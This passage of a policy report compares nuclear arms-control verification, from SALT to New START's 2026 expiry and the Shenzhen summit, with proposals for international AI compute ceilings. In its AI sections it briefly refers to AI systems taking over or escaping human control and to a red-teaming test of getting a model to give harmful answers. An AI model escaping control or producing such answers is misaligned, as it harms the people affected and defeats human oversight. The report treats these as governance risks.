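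Inspectors could also see that a launcher was out of use without being sure that it would stay that way. The United States had converted some bombers and submarine tubes so that they no longer counted under the treaty. Russia complained, including in a letter to Congress, that it could not verify that the conversions were irreversible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, the treaty did not require them to be.

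### Why most rivals have no such system

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why other rivals seldom agree to limit their arms as these two did. An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither stronger relative to the other, so a deal to limit arms should leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a government can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors may also find out how to attack the country, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency–security trade-off*.

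In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. The more a cheater stands to gain, the better the monitoring must be to deter cheating. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1 unit and succeeds one time in ten, and the other side can offer a reward worth at most 10 for compliance. If success is worth 50 to the cheater, an attempt has an expected net gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since its new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the monitors detect it. To make the expected loss at least 4, the monitors must detect one failed attempt in three. If success is worth 90, they must detect nearly four in five. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a cheater gains more at zero.

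Monitoring can also reveal too much. If inspections would expose enough to make an attack attractive, the monitoring state may prefer attacking to keeping the deal, so the other state will not admit the inspectors. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both governments would honor it.

Their evidence starts with the years between the world wars, when the naval powers signed treaties on battleships without any inspection because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, much as data centers can switch between uses today, so a treaty would have needed intrusive inspections. Allied inspectors had done this successfully in defeated Germany. But Britain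 refused inspections at home in the early 1930s because they would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Inspectors could also count missiles in silos and on submarines without making them much easier to attack. Satellites had already found the silos, so confirming their positions gave away little. Submarines survive by hiding at sea, but they can be counted in the shipyard or in port. New START's inspectors could examine missiles on a submarine at its base without learning where it went on patrol. Monitors at Votkinsk counted mobile missiles at the factory gate because the missiles' safety depended on nobody knowing where they were afterwards. The covers, the 15-minute limit and the Russian camera let inspectors count warheads without learning much else.

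Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making SALT I possible. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections that the Soviets rejected and some American officials privately disliked. Satellites are a plausible but incomplete explanation, because American ones had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although the pictures later improved. The Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States and much less to lose from stopping.

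In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and place, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final INF Treaty gave each side continuous access to only one of the other's plants, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. This supports the argument that better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. But Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders had stopped believing their own generals' warnings about espionage, so the danger seemed smaller partly because different people were judging it. If researchers can tell how severe the trade-off was only from what governments thought at the time, they will struggle to predict where the next deal is possible.

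The trade-off did the most damage in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger inspectors posed to the regime. Most American officials assumed he was hiding weapons.

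Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector as one remedy, but this works only if neither side can infiltrate the inspectors, as the United States did in Iraq. They also argue that without the trade-off Iraq could have proved its honesty and the war of 2003 would not have happened. That is harder to accept, because inspectors returned in November 2002 with much wider access, including to the palaces, and found no stockpiles, yet the United States invaded four months later. Iraq's cooperation was arguably still grudging, and four months may have been too short to make up for a decade of obstruction. But the United States had made removing Saddam its official policy in 1998, so he had little reason to expect that full openness would save him.

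## The 2023 suspension of New START and its expiry in 2026

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, meaning it stopped carrying out its duties under the treaty without formally leaving it, but it promised to stay below the treaty's ceilings. The United States and the Soviet Union had kept to limits without a working treaty before. They observed most of SALT II's ceilings for more than six years, although it never entered into force.

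### SALT II without ratification

President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II in January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Washington and Moscow each said they would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called it fatally flawed when he ran for president, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The ceilings helped the Pentagon in one respect, since Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more extra warheads.

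Neither side treated the whole treaty as binding. The Soviet Union never came down to the final ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers, and was still about 200 above it in 1990. Both governments did observe the lower ceilings on missiles with MIRVs, by retiring old weapons as new ones arrived.

The United States and the Soviet Union also argued about violations of SALT II, which allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. Moscow declared the SS-24 as its new type, then also deployed the SS-25, which it called a modernized SS-13. American analysts thought the SS-25 could lift considerably more than the SS-13, which would have made it a second new type, but Moscow disputed their figures for the older missile. The Soviet Union was also encrypting the test telemetry that might have settled the dispute.

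SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. On May 27, 1986, Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the treaty's limits. That November the Air Force put its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over the combined ceiling of 1,320 on such bombers and missiles with MIRVs. Moscow said it would go on observing the limits for the time being. The number of Soviet land-based warheads, which SALT II had done most to restrain, hardly changed in the next three years. Relations were improving by then, so it is hard to tell how much the ceiling still mattered.

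SALT II had no inspections to lose when the Senate failed to approve it. New START did, and its warhead ceiling depended on them.

### Russia's announcement and the American response

In August 2022, while the two governments were discussing how to restart the inspections that the pandemic had stopped, Russia told the United States that Russian bases were temporarily closed to inspectors. It complained that Western sanctions, including closed airspace and visa restrictions, kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. American officials replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. In late November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in Cairo a day before it was due to open. On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing the inspections and the meeting.

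Putin announced the suspension in a speech to parliament on February 21. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack such bases while also asking to inspect them. He also said any further talks would have to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The Foreign Ministry promised the same day that Russia would stay within the ceilings until the treaty expired in February 2026, and would keep warning the United States before missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

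The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, but had no clause on suspension. General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty if the other side has seriously broken it, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally since it was signed. Russia claimed both. The United States denied breaking the treaty, and regarded the war in Ukraine as no excuse because it was Russia's own doing. The dispute mattered in practice because, if Russia was still bound, the United States could respond with *countermeasures* and stop meeting some of its obligations to press Russia to resume its own, without ending the treaty.

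Russia declined to provide the full database update due at the end of March 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. In May the State Department published the American totals anyway (1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers) and asked Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. On June 1 the United States stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing telemetry, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews. It kept giving launch warnings and said that it, too, would stay within the treaty's ceilings. American officials said every step was reversible if Russia returned to the treaty.

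### Judging Russian numbers without data

Each year the State Department still had to tell Congress whether Russia was complying. In its report on 2022, the department judged that Russia had not gone significantly over the ceilings. It was less sure in its report on 2024, judging that Russia had probably been close to the warhead ceiling for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number.

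The doubt arose partly because Russia's last declaration had put it one warhead below the ceiling while it was still replacing old missiles with new ones that can carry more. A regiment of nine mobile Topol missiles carries nine warheads. Replacing them with nine Yars missiles, which can carry an estimated four each, could raise that to 36. Russia could stay under the ceiling by loading the Yars lightly or removing warheads elsewhere, as it had for years, but American inspectors could no longer open a missile to check.

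American analysts could check the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers much more easily than the limit on warheads. Russia had last declared 540, so it would have needed 161 more to exceed the limit, and satellites would have seen new silos, mobile launchers and submarines on that scale long before they were ready. Losing the inspections therefore damaged confidence in the warhead limit much more than in the limit on missiles and bombers, which was similar to the limits in SALT.

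State Department analysts could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the ceiling by a few warheads, but they did not find that it had. A few warheads above 1,550 would have given Russia almost no advantage. The suspension's main harm was that a larger excess, if Russia had wanted one, would have taken longer to notice.

### The offer to observe the ceilings for another year

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. So on September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that Russia observe the ceilings for a year after the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, if the United States did the same. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), recorded two days after the expiry, Jeffrey Lewis points out that the offer kept the treaty's numerical limits but dropped its definitions and verification.

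Trump told reporters in October that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me". Moscow says that Washington never replied, but Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. In January Trump told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, it expired. On the day it did, he called it badly negotiated and said that American experts should work on a better one. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that any new agreement had to include China.

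Axios then reported that Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, had reached an informal understanding with the Russians in Abu Dhabi that both sides would stay within the ceilings for six months while they began to discuss a new treaty. American officials denied it, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would keep to the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so. If there was a six-month understanding, it ran out in early August.

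Even a sincere promise would have been hard to interpret. Lewis gives the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Moscow calls intermediate-range and has placed in Belarus. The Pentagon says it derives from the RS-26, which Russia once tested at about 5,800 kilometers, just over the threshold for an intercontinental missile. Lewis thinks the deployment broke New START. With the treaty gone, Russia can classify the missile either way, and the United States can do the same with its own borderline cases.

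New START's expiry in 2026 left the United States and Russia, for the first time since 1972, without any treaty in force that limited their nuclear weapons or their defenses against them. Many commentators said that the two countries had no limits for the first time in half a century. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, corrects them by pointing to the long gap after SALT I expired. Lewis replies that the ABM Treaty was still in force then.

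### Deployed forces since February 2026

DeCamp, writing at the end of September for a news site that opposes American military intervention, reports no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is a single secondary account, and a government could add warheads without being detected. Lewis and Stein think this is most likely to happen on American submarines. A submarine that returns to port with four warheads on each of its 20 missiles could leave with six on each, adding 40 warheads, and Russia would have no way to know.

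Adding launchers takes longer and is easier to see. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines. Lewis believes the Navy did this reversibly, as Russia complained while the treaty was in force. Reopening all 56 tubes and putting a missile with four warheads in each would add 224 warheads. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to convert the tubes back, but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 1, 2026, about three weeks after the treaty expired. No comparable Russian effort is known.

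The latest public estimates do not show what has changed. The Stockholm institute's 2026 totals, more than 5,000 warheads for each country, include warheads in storage and awaiting dismantlement, so they would stay the same if the United States moved 200 warheads from storage to its submarines. The institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,718. Both figures exceed New START's limit of 1,550 mainly because they include the bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases, most of which the treaty did not count. Since the two governments stopped exchanging data, outside analysts have had to start from the last declarations and adjust for what they can see.

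### Why the numbers outlasted the treaty

If the ceilings did hold after 2023, one explanation is that they barely constrained either country, since neither had new missiles ready that would have exceeded them. Russia was fighting an expensive war and having trouble with the Sarmat, the missile meant to replace its SS-18s. A Sarmat apparently blew up in its silo during a test in September 2024. The United States was years behind schedule in replacing the Minuteman III.

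The United States and Russia both had warheads in storage and could have loaded them onto their partly empty missiles within months or a few years, at modest cost. They probably held back because each expected the other to respond in kind, which would have left neither better off. The same reasoning made a ceiling acceptable in the first place, and it still applies after the treaty is gone, but only while each side thinks it would notice if the other started adding warheads first.

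That confidence has been falling since 2020, and SALT II is a poor guide to how long the restraint can last without it, because in the 1980s both sides could still count most of what they had promised to limit. An American planner today has to allow for Russian warheads that inspectors would once have ruled out, and may recommend adding American warheads as a precaution. A Russian planner can reason the same way, so both countries could exceed the ceilings without either government having decided to break them. No public evidence shows that this has happened yet.

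The legal status of both SALT II and New START depended on politics that had little to do with missiles. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped SALT II in the Senate, and the Russian invasion of Ukraine led to the dispute that ended New START's inspections. Russian officials openly link arms control to wider relations. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told journalists on October 20 that talks needed clear improvements in the American approach to Russia and that he saw no conditions for resuming them, according to Interfax. On the same day, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for an urgent return to talks, Vedomosti reports, and Putin had said on October 1 that Russia was ready. Moscow may be addressing two audiences, or may want talks without appearing to ask for them.

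Peskov expects any talks to be long and technical, as past ones were. START I took nine years to negotiate. New START took about a year, but relations were good then and the negotiators could borrow from START I.

### China and an equal ceiling

The United States wants China in the next agreement because its arsenal is growing. Outlook India reports Stockholm estimates that China has about 620 warheads and has added around 100 a year since 2023. The growth may be slower. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* gives the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2023 estimate as 410, which implies growth of about 70 a year over three years. At 100 a year, China would have more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, as the Pentagon projects. At 70, it would reach 1,000 a year or two later.

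China has consistently refused to join the talks. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said on October 16 that it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. She said the United States had a special responsibility to disarm first because of its huge arsenal. Russia has responded to the American demand that China join by saying that Britain and France should then join too. Both are reluctant for the same reason as China.

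China's position resembles that of the Soviet Union, which refused a freeze in 1964 and signed SALT I only after it had caught up in launchers. If China follows the same path, it will consider a ceiling when it has built most of what it wants. China would see a proportional ceiling now as worse, because the treaty would formally make it inferior, as the 1922 naval treaty did to Japan, which accepted the terms but later withdrew.

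Inspections would be a second obstacle. China has dug more than 300 missile silos since about 2020, and outsiders do not know how many hold missiles. A country with a few hundred warheads may rely on that uncertainty to protect them, so it would give up more by opening its silos than Russia or the United States did.

A ceiling high enough not to bind might avoid the first problem. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites Lewis's observation that China would probably stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. Beijing could therefore promise to observe the limit without giving anything up. The council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. The deal would also be hard to defend in Washington, where many strategists worry about fighting Russia and China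 at once and would compare their combined 1,400 launchers with America's 700. However, SALT II's ceiling on missiles with MIRVs was just as generous at first, and it began to matter once the forces grew enough to reach it.

The American and Chinese governments have barely discussed any of this. Their officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow up, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

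### The Shenzhen summit

Trump raised the subject of nuclear weapons when he, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders as a group. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," he said, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. He told Fox News that morning that a country needs only about ten, and that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 if they stopped their own buildup. On the flight home he told Reuters that it was "hard to do psychologically" for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. That cut would still have left the United States with more than three times as many weapons as China.

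Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". China has long supported abolition in principle while rejecting limits on its own arsenal for now. Beijing considers these positions consistent because it thinks the largest powers should disarm first. Gromyko's 1946 proposal had the same advantage for the weaker side. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission might have been a signal, but Ryabkov said the next day that he understood China's position to be unchanged.

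The first three of the joint declaration's four points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but give no numbers or dates. According to The Korea Times, Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

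Kimball calls this useful but insufficient. In January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had repeated the sentence about nuclear war and also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Nobody could check a warhead freeze without inspections, and the State Department has faced the same difficulty since 2023.

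Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* defends the summit by comparing it with February, when the three governments had no joint channel and it was unclear whether China would ever join the other two in talks. By that comparison the meeting was progress, though a dialogue on risks may not lead to limits.

The more likely results are *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement to give advance notice of missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do Russia and China, and China voluntarily gave notice of its long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The council also suggests that China set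 up a round-the-clock center like those in Washington and Moscow, which still operate even though New START has expired. The Americans used those centers on September 11, 2001, to assure the Kremlin that their military alert was not aimed at Russia.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai expects informal restraint instead of a treaty for the rest of the decade. Ryabkov told Interfax on November 20 that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether between two countries or three. He said Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from everything else that affects strategic stability, a condition that has slowed such talks before. By November 26 the governments had not scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser. Ushakov said the foreign ministries could arrange the next steps.

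## What a ceiling on AI compute would limit, and how it differs from a halt

No government has agreed with a rival to limit its own computing power for AI, so such ceilings exist only as proposals. The proposals count compute because, like SALT's launchers, it is easier to measure than the capability it provides. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. They would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how many computing operations (FLOP) the training will use.

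### What a ceiling could count

The best-known proposals limit the size of a single training run. Developers could still buy any number of chips, serve any number of customers and train any number of models below the limit. If chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in under three hours, or about 3,000 such runs a year. The 1974 ceiling on underground nuclear tests, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, likewise capped the size of each test but not the number of tests.

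A ceiling on cluster size limits how many connected chips a developer may use together, and so how fast it can complete a run. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A small cluster makes a large run impractical but not impossible. Developers might split one run among several clusters. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by a fast connection or work on the same task.

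A ceiling on a country's installed chips would resemble the SALT limits on launchers. The closest attempt so far was an export rule that the United States imposed on other countries in January 2025. It would have limited most countries to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless buyers obtained special status. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Under such a ceiling, a country could still use its chips as it liked, including all at once to train a single model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. A country with 50,000 H100s could match that in about four months.

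Governments could instead limit how fast the stock of chips grows. A limit of one doubling a year would still allow a 128-fold increase in seven years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and derive that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too. But their assumptions rule out the case that many supporters of limits fear most, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips.

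Companies could also keep all their chips and limit the share they use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift compute away from capabilities research. Its example is a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to prepare something stronger.

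A ceiling on the research share allows more research compute as a company grows. If the company in the example cut its research share from 64 to 15 percent, it would return to its original amount of research compute once its stock of chips had grown 4.3 times. That would take about two years if the stock doubled annually. The ceiling also requires a definition of capabilities research, because many experiments make models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all of these as capabilities research, but concede that they cannot give a precise definition.

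Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that limiting research compute might work better than delaying large training runs. If researchers keep improving algorithms during a delay, the unused improvements could make capabilities jump when the runs resume, and a rival could steal them in the meantime. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favor moving compute away from the riskiest research, but only if the automation of AI research first passes a threshold for severe risk. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides.

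Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other limits, partly because developers could game it. For instance, a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would score badly on ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training.

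### Thresholds that trigger duties

Two laws already contain compute thresholds, but neither forbids a training run of any size. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model should not be classified this way.

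California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

These laws are closer to New START's notifications than to its ceilings. Governments learn from them who is building the largest models, but a developer that meets its duties can build a larger one next year. What happens when a developer passes a threshold also matters more than the number itself. The MIRI draft would ban new models at 10^24 FLOP, while European law imposes duties starting at ten times that amount.

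### Proposals that would forbid training runs

The idea of an international ceiling on training runs goes back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their proposed treaty would ban developing AI systems above a compute threshold agreed by governments. The parties would also prepare emergency plans, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it.

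The MIRI draft would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without supervision. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, so either country could stop it. The draft would ban any run above 10^24. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities.

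A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they could stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them. Without this limit, a developer could take an existing model trained with more compute than the ceiling allows and keep training it.

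Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with today's algorithms. They set the lowest threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They call all their numbers guesses that need more study. The draft allows exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and developers could keep running existing models.

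*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A through a story about the next 14 years. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI companies would otherwise have fully automated their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure early on, and the whole world stops new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under rules that require leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, any data center that trains AI would record the size of its runs in a public database.

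A second, longer pause begins in 2035, when AI systems can outperform the best human experts. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, write that it can continue indefinitely if researchers still do not know how to make more powerful systems safe. Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that under Plan A's limits on training, companies could still run existing models, sell products based on them and do safety research.

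Plan A would let total compute keep growing, with no fixed ceiling. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap-and-trade system to keep growth to one doubling a year, in which governments issue a limited number of permits that holders can sell. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan holds back software from about 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The second increase is close to one doubling a year, but the first is much faster. Plan A would do roughly the opposite of SALT I's freeze on launchers, because it would limit how much AI software improved while the number of chips grew.

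Forethought objects that this makes breakout more dangerous. If the deal collapsed in 2040, each side would have about 10,000 times as much compute to race with as in 2030. The AI Futures Project wants the extra compute partly because it could help with safety research. A ceiling on installed chips would leave less compute both for a race and for safety research.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism, that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what chips are doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. The MIRI draft includes such a procedure, in which a technical body proposes changes to the thresholds and its director can impose urgent ones for 30 days. The United States and China must both agree to keep the urgent changes after that.

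| Proposal | What it would limit | Level | What it would leave free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Size of training runs | A threshold for governments to agree on | Development below the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Training runs, unmonitored clusters and research | 10^24 FLOP for training; 10^23 for post-training; 16 H100-equivalents | Existing models, small runs, approved medium runs and narrow uses |
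| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | New training, then more capable models; growth of compute | No new runs at first; a pause from 2035 to 2040; one doubling a year | Existing models, safety research and a growing stock of chips |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | 15 percent | The size of the stock, customer services and safety research |

### A ceiling above, at or below the frontier

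The effect of a ceiling on training runs depends on where governments set it. A limit of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have let xAI double the size of its Grok 4 run, so it would have restrained only future models. SALT II's ceiling on missiles with MIRVs had a similar effect at first. A limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have stopped growth at the existing maximum, as SALT I did for land-based launchers.

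MIRI's draft would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the amount estimated for Grok 4. The naval treaty of 1922 and START I also set limits below what countries already had, but the parties had to scrap or convert the excess. A trained model is a set of files that its developer can copy, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to delete one. Companies would keep their most capable models but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft would therefore halt frontier training, even though it is written as a ceiling.

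A halt also needs a definition of what has to stop, and that may require a number. If governments paused only "frontier" training, inspectors would need a way to tell frontier runs from routine ones, such as a FLOP threshold. Plan A avoids this problem in its first phase by stopping all new training, which amounts to a ceiling of zero, but this would also stop training at small companies and university laboratories.

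The difference between a ceiling and a halt matters more over time. Finke points out that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than the amounts in common use, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. There was already evidence for this when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. They describe V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as near the state of the art in August 2025, although DeepSeek trained it with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. A limit that cut the largest runs by a factor of 500 would have set capabilities back by much less than that.

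The MIRI draft also restricts research, because otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the FLOP limit to hold capabilities still. The draft lets them lower the limit too. The restricted areas listed in MIRI's *Summary* include more efficient AI chips, ways of spreading a training run across distant computers, and methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for powerful general-purpose systems. Governments would still permit research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. No strategic arms treaty went this far to stop engineers from improving the weapons it limited, although the ABM Treaty banned the development of some kinds of missile defense.

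### When a limit would rise or end

The treaties on strategic offensive weapons had expiry dates, but supporters of limits on AI usually want them to last until the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an international AI project that proceeds cautiously. They expect that meeting these conditions might take decades.

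Finke examines how a treaty could set rules for raising or ending a ceiling on training compute. He assumes that governments would raise the ceiling in steps, and calls the trigger for each step a *relaxation condition*. A *termination condition* would end the agreement for good. He thinks a good condition should reflect whether the danger has fallen, leave little room for dispute, let states keep control of their own affairs and have worked in earlier treaties. He gives the most weight to the first criterion and the least to the last.

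A fixed time limit on the ceiling is easy to check and has plenty of precedents, but AI does not become safer just because time has passed. Companies that expected the ceiling to lapse could also spend its last year preparing for a burst of training. A period without serious AI incidents would be better evidence of safety, but still weak, because the ceiling would have kept the most dangerous systems from being built. Someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could also cause an incident on purpose. Governments could instead keep the ceiling until an international AI project replaced competing companies, but a state essential to that project could then block any change by staying out.

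Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's readiness as the most accurate condition for raising the ceiling, but it is hard to define. He describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, none had succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first test would have raised the ceiling too soon.

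Finke proposes imposing the limit first and settling the conditions for raising it later. Countries would accept a ceiling for five years and create an organization to propose those conditions, which would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the ceiling for two more years or end it. He borrows the two stages from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries promised research and left binding limits for later.

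The deadline would put pressure on the parties to agree, but a country that wanted the ceiling to end could refuse every proposal and wait. The first SALT agreement's five-year term ran out before its successor was ready.

Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. His main worry is a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took about four months, so he thinks members should be free to respond within that time. New START and SALT I had similar notice periods.

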